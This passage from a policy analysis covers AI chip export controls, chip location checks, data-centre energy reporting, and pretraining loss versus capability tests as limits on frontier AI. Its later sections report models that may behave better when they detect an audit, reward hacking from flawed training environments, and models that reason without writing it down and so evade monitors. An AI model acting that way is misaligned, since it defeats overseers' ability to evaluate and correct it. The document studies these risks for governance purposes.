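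Malaysia is also moving much more slowly than the United States. The government expects to bring its data centre bill to parliament in 2027, while operators with large Chinese customers need their US licences by mid-February. In late November the ministry had still not issued official guidance to these operators because it was seeking clarification from Washington. Malaysian data centres will therefore have to answer their American suppliers' questions about customers before Malaysian law requires them to provide such information.

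### Could the chips report their own location?

A company's report can be false. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would direct BIS to require a way of tracking where advanced chips are after export. Mondaq (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in 2026 with overwhelming support, and that the Senate included a companion version in its annual defence bill. As of early December, negotiators had not settled which chip provisions would be in the final bill. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House supported adding some restrictions. Nvidia has begun requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

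One method relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the answer takes *t* seconds and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip can be no further away than

d = v × t / 2.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a request and receives the answer within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 500 kilometres away, or 750 kilometres if the signals travelled at the full speed of light. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in China. The dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers that US prosecutors described earlier in 2026 could not have passed this test, because they had no working chip to sign the answer.

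The method is better at confirming that a chip is nearby than at proving that it has moved. A response that takes 40 milliseconds could come from anywhere within 4,000 kilometres, including Malaysia and southern China, and a slow network can cause that much delay even if the chip has not moved. BIS would need trusted servers close to the data centres and a fair procedure for unclear results. A skilled thief might also extract the secret key from a chip and use it to respond from somewhere else. Some secure sites keep their computers off the internet, so their chips could not respond.

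There are also privacy and security objections. A complete record of chip locations would show competitors, spies and saboteurs where companies and governments keep their AI hardware. Any function that makes a chip answer outside messages gives hackers another target. Foreign buyers may also suspect that a government that can require location checks will later require a switch to turn the chips off. Checking only the country or region and having an independent body keep the records can reduce some of these concerns, but buyers would still have to trust whoever designed the system.

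Location checks would help against smuggling but not against remote access, because a company in Shanghai could train a model on a chip that is in Johor, where it should be. Customer checks would still be needed to address such rentals.

### A report with a ban behind it

Tying reports to a licence gives companies a strong reason to file them. Under the 2024 draft for frontier developers, the penalty for a missing report would have been $10,000. For an illegal export, the civil penalty is about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. On 1,000 H100s worth $40 million, that could be $80 million. BIS has a record of collecting such sums. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million, twice the value of the goods, for exporting to China without a licence.

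Companies that report their own violations may receive lighter penalties. The German company Bosch did so and cooperated, and in June it agreed to pay $36 million over shipments worth $72 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). The two cases differed in other ways, but BIS cited the Bosch settlement as an example of the benefits of disclosure. It now wants companies to report themselves if they served Chinese customers in ways that, on its reading, breached the 2023 control. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer first, which is sensible because the conduct might not have been illegal.

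Requiring reports before shipping chips also extends US influence abroad. BIS cannot easily inspect a data centre in Malaysia or fine a small reseller in Thailand, but both need chips that contain American technology and have to satisfy their supplier before the next shipment. BIS can also ask its questions while the company still wants the chips.

This arrangement is only partial evidence of what reporting itself does. If Chinese companies end up with less compute, the cause will be the ban rather than the monthly reports. The reports help officials run the ban by identifying shipments they can safely leave alone. The rule does not require American frontier developers to tell BIS anything about their training runs, so it does little to steer how they build their models. It could affect where cloud providers build data centres and which customers they accept.

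The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. BIS issued its advice on renting out computing power in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale sees BIS's support for the bill as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law.

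BIS responds that it regulates the chips, not the service. That seems convincing for new shipments, because export law has long considered how a buyer will use a product. It is much less convincing when a data centre accepts a new customer but the chips stay in the same rack under the same operator, because calling this a "transfer" stretches the word. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also describes BIS's claims about past rentals as contestable. Congress could remove most of the doubt for the future. A revised AI OVERWATCH Act, proposed for the defence bill, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

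Data centres and their suppliers will bear most of the cost. They have to trace owners, ask customers about their own customers, rewrite contracts and keep a running total of TPP across connected sites. A large cloud provider can spread this work over thousands of clients, but a small one may find it cheaper to turn away every customer with a Chinese connection, including those the rule would allow. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so some definitions may still improve, but companies have to comply in the meantime.

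Buyers may also turn to other suppliers, which is why Egan and Heim preferred customer checks to a rental ban. BIS made a related argument in January, saying that selling H200s to China would strengthen American technology. Chinese companies that can no longer rent Nvidia chips have more reason to buy Chinese ones. The rule also tightens controls on foreign factories that produce Chinese-designed chips, which makes this harder, but factories in China can still make them.

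Chinese customers could also use data centres in the United States. Chips installed there have not been exported, so the National Law Review concludes that the rule as written does not cover them. American officials could monitor a Chinese customer's training run most easily in a US data centre, but BIS never finished the 2024 draft rule that would have required the data centre's owner to report the run.

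## Energy filings by data centres as an indirect measure of compute

Training AI models takes a lot of electricity, whoever owns the data centre and wherever its customers are. Governments have begun to collect figures on this electricity use, mainly because they worry about household bills, the grid and the climate. The filings weren't designed to measure compute, but they cover data centres in the United States, which the November 2026 export rule leaves out. They usually come from a utility or the building's operator, not the AI developer.

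Existing figures for data centres' electricity use are poor. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) cites a national laboratory's estimate that US data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. Aldern explains in *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* that the federal government has had no way to check such estimates, because surveys of utilities usually sort customers only into residential, commercial, industrial and transport.

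### The federal survey

On November 27, 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Energy Department, proposed an annual survey of data centres. *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that the survey would cover every site whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 megawatt (MW). EIA expects about 1,400 filings a year, each taking just under nine hours to complete. It is accepting comments until January 26, 2027, and plans to run the first survey later that year.

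The notice does not list the questions, but EIA tried some out earlier in 2026. In March, EIA (2026) announced voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington State and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies operating data centres. It asked each company about at least one site. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) listed topics such as annual electricity use, on-site generation, cooling, floor area and "server metrics". Server metrics could include useful information about hardware, but neither document mentions AI chips or the share of a site's work that is training.

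The notice also does not say whether companies would have to answer. In the April letter, EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, said the agency planned a mandatory survey, and Senator Warren's office points to a 1974 law that lets EIA demand data from major energy users. But EIA has reason to be careful. In 2024 it used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners and, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*, stopped after two companies sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive. The new form also has no control number yet, and without one the government cannot penalise anyone for ignoring it.

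EIA would publish only aggregate figures, and confidentiality law generally bars officials from using an identifiable company's answers for anything except statistics. BIS therefore could not search the answers for a cluster that someone had failed to report. This protection should make companies more willing to answer honestly, but it makes the survey nearly useless for supervising a particular developer.

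### What utilities and grid operators report

Utilities will provide a second source of data. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, 2026 (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). According to the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 (*美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管*, 2026), the act requires EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, on which utilities report their electricity sales each year.

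Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) describes the bill's reporting clause as of November. The clause covered customers whose main purpose is to house computing, networking or data storage equipment, and it grouped AI training and inference with ordinary cloud services and cryptocurrency mining. A utility following that definition could report how much power its data centres use without knowing whether any of them trains AI models. EIA publishes Form 861 data for individual utilities, so if a small utility serves only one data centre, readers may be able to work out that site's consumption.

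Utilities may also miss power that a data centre generates for itself. According to an analysis cited by the Institute for Energy Research, a think tank, at least 46 data centres with a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts use this approach. That is nearly three times the average power of all US data centres in 2023, so much of it is presumably still planned or under construction. If these projects go ahead, a register based on utility sales could miss some of the largest AI sites. EIA's survey would be more likely to find them, because EIA asked operators about on-site generation in its pilots.

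Grid operators need information sooner than an annual survey can provide it. PJM runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, including Northern Virginia. According to 商傳媒, federal regulators have approved a proposal that requires utilities to enter customers using at least 50 MW in a register of large loads. A listing would show that a site draws a lot of power, but not what its computers are doing.

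Grid planners also want to know about projects that do not yet exist. Howland (2026) reports in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* that the Energy Department wants to be able to track continuously whether a project enters service or its developer delays, shrinks or cancels it. The aim is to charge the right customers for new power stations. For AI policy, the same record could give much earlier warning than the six months' notice BIS proposed in 2024, because a developer must arrange a large power supply long before training can start at the site. But many of the projects may never open, and those that do may change tenants.

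### Reports to environmental agencies

H.R. 9183, which Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced in June 2026, would require operators of AI data centres specifically to report to EPA every year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the bill covers sites above 50 MW that house equipment for training, running or deploying AI models. EPA would publish the reports except for confidential commercial information. A similar Senate bill in 2024 would have left reporting voluntary.

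The Senate companion, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026), lists electricity use and capacity, on-site and backup generation, water, pollution, noise and electronic waste. It also includes "performance per watt", which makes it the closest of these proposals to a compute report. Enforcement would be slow because EPA could penalise an operator only if it had filed nothing within six months of the deadline. The bill does not set the size of the penalty, and it would give the job to EPA while the agency is trying to end most of its greenhouse gas reporting.

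The proposed Data Center Oversight Act, which Edwards (2026) describes in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*, would have EIA publish the ownership and energy use of individual data centres, with fines of up to $1 million a day for missing or misleading reports. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) recommends that Congress make operators report the electricity they use for training separately from what they use for inference. That split would be more useful than a site's total to an authority looking for frontier developers, but it would be difficult to check because the same chips can do both.

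The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report to an EU database each year. The reports cover ownership, location, floor area, energy, water and reuse of waste heat. The reports include a measure of server capacity, but it relies on a benchmark for general-purpose servers, and operators do not have to state how many AI chips they have or whether they train models. The European Commission publishes national and EU totals but keeps figures for individual sites confidential.

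The Commission's first assessment found that only a little more than a third of the data centres it thought the duty covered had reported. Some of the others may have been small sites whose operators did not know about the rule, but an authority that relied on the database to find large clusters would not know whether the missing sites were small or large.

### From megawatts to operations

Suppose an official learns that a data centre can draw 100 MW and wants to know whether it exceeds 10^20 operations per second, the threshold for reporting a cluster under President Biden's executive order. The number of chips it can hold is roughly

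N = P / (PUE × w).

Here P is the total power of the site. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is P divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment, so it measures the overhead for cooling and electrical losses. The last term, w, is the power per installed chip, including its share of the server's power. Multiplying N by the peak speed of one chip gives the peak speed of the site.

Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* gives Nvidia's ratings as 700 watts for an H100 and 1,000 watts for the newer B200. Servers draw more power per chip because they also contain processors, memory and fans. Nvidia rates an eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts and the B200 version at about 14.3, or about 1.3 and 1.8 kilowatts per chip. The H100 figure is close to that of the Amazon cluster that Sastry and colleagues described, which works out at about 1.25 kilowatts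 per chip.

With a PUE of 1.2, which is plausible for a large new site, 100 MW can support about

100,000 / (1.2 × 1.3) ≈ 64,000 H100s

or

100,000 / (1.2 × 1.8) ≈ 46,000 B200s.

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and a B200 about 2,250 trillion. The site full of H100s reaches 6.3 × 10^19 operations per second, well below the threshold, while the one full of B200s reaches 1.04 × 10^20, just above it. The B200 site has about 28% fewer chips but is about 1.6 times as fast. A less efficient cooling system, with a PUE of 1.3, would bring the B200 site below the threshold.

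The same method shows how the thresholds for energy filings and related rules compare with those for compute.

| Power | Equivalent in H100s | Equivalent in B200s |
|---|---|---|
| 500 kW of computing equipment (EU database) | 380 | 280 |
| 1 MW of computing equipment (proposed US survey) | 770 | 560 |
| 20 MW for the whole site (cost rules in the new US act) | 12,800 | 9,300 |
| 50 MW for the whole site (PJM register, H.R. 9183) | 32,000 | 23,000 |

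By coincidence, a site at the threshold of the proposed US survey could hold about 760 H100s, the number needed to reach the 12 million TPP threshold in the export rule on renting compute. The 50 MW filings would cover any single site large enough to meet the 2023 cluster threshold with either chip, but also many sites that do no frontier training.

H.R. 9183 could remove much of the guesswork from estimating a site's compute. If an operator reported the electrical power of its computing equipment and the equipment's performance in operations per second per watt, multiplying the two would give the site's computing speed, whatever type of chip it used. But EPA would first have to define "performance", and could choose a measure that does not translate into operations. Operators would also have good reason to claim that the figure was a trade secret.

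Annual electricity consumption can be used to estimate how much training a site could have done, but not whether it did any. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^26 operations would use about 110 gigawatt-hours on H100s, or about 67 on B200s, including cooling. A 100 MW site running at full power all year uses 876 gigawatt-hours, enough for about eight such runs on H100s or 13 on B200s, but it might have spent the whole year answering chatbot users' questions. Hourly readings might distinguish the two uses, since training draws steadier power, but the pattern would be less clear at a site that hosts several customers.

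### Checking power against imports, images and permits

Malaysia plans to collect figures on both electricity use and the number of chips in data centres, but Tom's Hardware objects to using the first to estimate the second. Chips do not always draw their rated power, different models draw different amounts, and an outsider may not know how much power goes to cooling or what else is in the servers. Months can also pass between importing chips and switching them on. The article concludes that reliable verification would require inspectors to count the hardware or a way to track individual chips.

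Energy filings are poorly suited to estimating an exact number of chips, but they would still reveal large discrepancies. An operator that had imported 10,000 H100s for one site would need about 15.6 MW to run them at full load. If the site never drew more than 4 MW, even long after the chips arrived, it could be running only about 2,600 of them at full load. Ordinary variation in cooling or workload would not explain that gap. A delayed opening or idle chips might, but an inspector would have a reason to visit. If the operator had sold only 1,000 of the 10,000, the difference would be too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in the estimate.

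A determined smuggler could also waste electricity to make the figures match. Replacing the demand of 7,400 missing H100s would take about 11.5 MW, which costs around $10 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chips would be worth nearly $300 million. Equipment to consume the power, such as old servers or heaters, would cost little compared with the chips. Power data is therefore more useful for detecting careless diversion than a well-funded scheme, unless someone also inspects the inside of the building.

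Satellite images can help find unreported data centres. Aldern describes a Harvard-led study that used the locations and footprints of 403 very large US data centres to estimate that they consume about 82 terawatt-hours a year. The study's estimate for Virginia was about 15% of the state's electricity sales, while Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, calculated that data centres bought 28% of the electricity it sold there. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the study included only very large sites that the researchers could verify and Dominion does not serve the whole state, but the gap still suggests how much electricity use an outside estimate can miss.

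Images taken over several months show construction progress. Epoch AI estimates the power of large AI sites partly from the cooling equipment visible on and around their buildings. This equipment is a better guide than floor area because its capacity has to match the power used inside. Companies often have to apply for permits before they build, and these permits include details that images cannot show, such as the rated output of generators.

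Energy filings are most useful when they can be compared with physical observations of a site. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, used aerial photographs to count 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis, although the company had applied for a permit covering 15. Without access to any confidential report, the group showed that the site could generate much more electricity than the application implied, though the photographs could not show which chips the turbines powered or what xAI was training.

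### Siting, cost and public consent

Energy rules are already starting to influence where companies build. The new act prevents utilities from charging other customers for the extra cost of serving a data centre of 20 MW or more that connects on or after December 3, 2026. States may also require a data centre to arrange its own new generation or accept limits on when it draws power from the grid. The bill that Legal 500 described would let them award connections to the projects that benefit other customers most, instead of in order of application. According to the National Law Review's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026), the act makes the cost and conditions of utility service central to choosing a site.

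These rules directly set who pays and who gets power. The filings support them by showing how large each load is and whether a promised project has opened, so disclosure alone should not get credit for any change in where companies build.

Electricity prices will probably do little to change what frontier developers train. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a 100 MW site at full power costs about $61 million a year, while 64,000 H100s would cost about $2.6 billion. A 20% price rise would add about $12 million a year, less than 0.5% of the cost of the chips. Paying for new power stations and lines could add much more, but a company that has committed billions to chips is likely to mind a year's delay more than a higher bill. A state that can decide who gets connected first therefore has more influence than one that can only raise the price.

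Public consent could matter even more. A poll cited by Scripps News' *Congress moves to shield consumers from AI data center power bills* found that nearly two-thirds of Americans were extremely or very concerned about data centres' effect on energy prices, and 57% about their effect on water supplies. Published energy figures, unlike confidential compute reports, reach residents, who can act on them by challenging a planning application or voting out a local official. Nobody has yet measured whether energy filings change how data-centre companies behave.

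Residents who object to higher bills or noisy turbines may be satisfied if the company pays for its own power station or moves to another county, even though it can still train exactly the same model. A few politicians do want to restrict construction to influence AI itself. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would halt new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from the dangers of AI. It would control construction directly, and would also stop data centres that have nothing to do with frontier models.

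Environmental targets could even increase compute. An operator that wants to report better performance per watt has a reason to replace H100s with B200s, which in the example above raises a site's speed by about 64% without using more power. A local limit of 100 MW would have the same effect, since the operator could grow only by installing more efficient chips. Limiting megawatts would therefore suit a government that wanted to protect the grid, but slowing frontier training would require a limit on computing operations.

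An authority supervising AI development could best use the grid registers as a list of sites to investigate. If developers or cloud providers had to report their clusters, officials could compare those reports with every load above 50 MW and question the operators of unreported sites. The law would have to allow grid operators to share the addresses, and the authority would need the power to demand answers. The United States now has the beginnings of such a register, but it has no compute reports on domestic training runs to compare with it.

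## A rival measure: reporting how well a model predicts text

Even complete and honest compute reports would be of little use if a model's training compute no longer indicated what the model could do. For years the two rose together. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that developers got most of their progress from more computing power, with gains regular enough to be described by "scaling laws". By late 2026 the link had weakened so much that leading scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly debated what to measure instead.

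### Where the link has weakened

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and often far fewer. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, notes that this is below the thresholds in the California and New York laws. The abandoned American reporting duty had the same threshold, so it could have missed most of that year's Claude models. Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish was describing single training runs, and a legal count that adds synthetic data and later fine-tuning could be higher.

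Better training methods explain much of this. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on the same hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Some of that probably came from keeping the chips busier, which does not reduce the number of operations, and tricks that work on a tiny model may not work on a large one. But a frontier developer that did cut operations 33-fold could train a model that once needed 10^26 operations with about 3 × 10^24, below even the European threshold.

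METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic tracks its models with a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and a count of operations cannot capture this kind of progress. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI for research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that number.

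Developers also do much more reinforcement learning than they used to. In this stage, which follows pretraining on a huge body of text, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. A contributor to the forum discussion *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimated that for xAI's Grok 4, reinforcement learning had used almost as much compute as pretraining. A compute report can capture this if the law requires developers to count both stages. A developer that used 6 × 10^25 operations on each would then report 1.2 × 10^26, whereas counting only pretraining would put it well under 10^26. The total would still not show how much ability either stage had added.

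Reasoning models also use more compute after training, because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time developers expanded this practice. Developers were also expanding reinforcement learning in those months, so the two effects are hard to separate. The fourth measure, which showed no speed-up, gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* is more sceptical about how much of the progress comes from heavier use of compute. A report on a training run leaves out the compute a model uses to answer. Reports on clusters and cloud bills would at least show how much capacity a company has for it.

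Distillation from a stronger model also weakens the link. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cites a 2024 report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but used it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of releasing it. Producing the training data takes little compute. At two operations per parameter per token, a trillion-parameter model could write a trillion tokens with 2 × 10^24 operations, or 2% of the American threshold. Most of the compute goes into training the stronger model. A duty that covers unreleased models, as the BIS proposal did, would catch that training run, but it would not reveal which smaller models the stronger one was used to improve.

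Spreading training over distant sites makes compute harder for outsiders to see, though no worse as a guide to a model's ability. A run of 10^26 operations on H100s over 90 days would draw about 51 MW at a single site, just enough to appear in PJM's register of large loads. Spread over ten sites, it would draw about 5 MW at each and appear in none of the 50 MW filings, though EIA's proposed survey would still include the sites. An honest developer would report about the same total in both cases.

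### How to score a prediction

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text rather than the compute used to train it. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To calculate the loss, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average over the text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

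Suppose the test text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Then

loss = (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 ≈ 0.77

perplexity = e^0.77 ≈ 2.2.

On average, the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9 would have a loss of 0.51 and a perplexity of 1.7. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

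The score depends heavily on which text the model has to predict. Computer code is usually easier to predict than conversation because it follows strict rules and repeats itself. But a model trained on little code will predict it badly even if it writes good English. OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code, and acknowledges that the results are a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those older models were trained on.

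Tokens cause another problem, because developers divide text into them differently. Imagine two models that predict a 120-byte passage equally well, with a total loss of 24. If one model's software divides the passage into 30 tokens, its average loss is 0.8. If the other's divides it into 24, its average is 1.0. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes removes the difference:

bits per byte = total loss / (number of bytes × ln 2) = 24 / (120 × 0.693) ≈ 0.29.

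Both models get this score. But it makes them comparable only if they have read the same passage.

### Twelve days of published figures

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47% as the loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76. That seems a small change, given that it separates the first ChatGPT from a system that solves famous open problems.

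Pachocki expects further "transformative" abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures, and not to cross them until they have reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

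OpenAI's loss has fallen unevenly. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, despite being almost three years apart. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. 机器之心 gives the range as four to ten times and adds that measured capabilities did not speed up nearly as much. Toby Ord, a researcher who studies AI progress, worried that the shape of the loss curve might be an artefact of measurement, because OpenAI had only a small amount of test text and, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, had changed how it divided text into tokens.

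Microsoft soon showed that two companies can compare scores. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's text and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies happen to use the same tokens. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called the company's access to the text a special case and suggested bits per byte for wider comparisons.

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned Pachocki's idea into a company proposal. They want evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and they want developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before crossing each limit. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of "model IQ". The proposal did not specify who would enforce the limits. Outsiders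 cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its private code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's curve. It runs from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, and 0.225 for an internal one. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Anthropic and OpenAI use different texts and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. The numbers therefore do not mean that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI.

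### Kaplan's case against a limit on loss

Kaplan values loss as a research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit, and his most serious objection is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Three of OpenAI's models and a fourth with a lower loss illustrate the problem.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
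|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Loss also failed to track capability across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which all had a loss of 0.279 while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses the gains from reasoning, which is why he wanted to combine it with other measures. He sees pretraining as the source of new abilities and reinforcement learning as a way of drawing them out. On that view, a limit on loss restricts a model's potential abilities before anybody knows what it can do. This is a reasonable defence of using loss as an early warning, but a weaker defence of using it as a limit, because a developer could stay within the limit for years while drawing out more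 and more abilities.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is too easy to game. A developer under a limit would want its loss to look worse. It could change how training slows down at the end, add other training goals, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. None of this need harm the finished product, and customers do not pay for low loss. Making a model look weaker on a capability index, by contrast, would require either selling a worse product or lying. Outside evaluators could address the unfamiliar format by choosing the test text and running the test themselves, but they could do little about a developer that deliberately trained its model to a slightly worse loss.

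Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. He cites an automated audit in which a lower score means less misbehaviour. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base model of the four, 2.67.

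That is weak evidence, as Kaplan accepts. It covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better just for the audit. According to METR's *Notes*, recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of alignment from tests of ability. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that stronger base models are harder to monitor because they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan grants that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its written reasoning better than earlier models did. He replies that the models used as monitors will improve too, but nobody has measured which danger is greater.

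Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and figures on how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to allow. Developers would also wait before using a new model to build the next one.

### Three things a developer could report

Compute, loss and capability tests become available at different times and have different weaknesses.

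| | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer knows it | Before training, as a plan | During pretraining, with forecasts from smaller runs | After training, and sometimes only after release |
| Who else can check it | Cloud providers, and roughly anyone with power data | Someone with access to the base model and suitable text | Testers with access to the finished model |
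| How to game it | Split runs, leave out stages, train on another model's outputs | Choose a convenient text or worsen the score in training | Hold back effort, or train for the test |
| What it gives away | The size and timing of plans | How far the developer has got | Abilities, including dangerous ones |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what governments care about, but they become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Understanding AI cites MMLU, a set of exam questions on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't memorized the answer key cannot score much above 93%. Harder tests can be very imprecise. METR rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours.

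Anthropic's preferred index is no easier to check than OpenAI's loss, since each company recommends a measure that only it can calculate in full. According to *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on the subject, Anthropic's index relies mostly on private benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with those of the public index it grew out of. Anthropic also tested its own models with the best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones.

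Another drawback of using loss as an agreed limit is that nobody knows its floor, the lowest possible value. Suppose OpenAI's loss falls from 0.76 to 0.73. That removes about a fifth of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but half if the floor is 0.70. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger leaps in ability, so lowering the agreed limit by equal amounts would not change the risk equally.

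Secrecy matters for all three. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that companies usually treat pretraining figures as closely guarded trade secrets, and OpenAI acknowledged that it was giving competitors a clearer picture of where it stood. But a loss figure does not reveal how a company achieved it. McCandlish made that distinction when he defended Anthropic's redactions to METR's report, saying in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing what drove the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster.

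Compute and loss together show how efficient a developer's training methods are, which neither figure shows alone. If two developers reach the same loss on the same text, one with 10^26 operations and the other with 2 × 10^25, the second has methods five times as efficient. This comparison would help an authority decide when a compute threshold is out of date, but it would also be valuable to rivals, which is a good argument for reporting both figures in confidence.

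### What compute reports could still do

Compute remains the only one of the three measures that outsiders can check without access to the model, and the only one available before training begins. It also still matters to AI development. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its loss mostly to long-term investments in research and compute. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all consume it. But he argues that a company might now stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations.

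This suggests that companies should report their total compute as well as their largest run. A developer with 200,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform about 2.5 × 10^27 operations in a year, 25 times the American threshold, without training a model that crosses it. Reports on training runs alone would miss this developer. Officials who also had a report on its cluster would still not know how good its models were, but they would know where to send evaluators to measure loss and test abilities.

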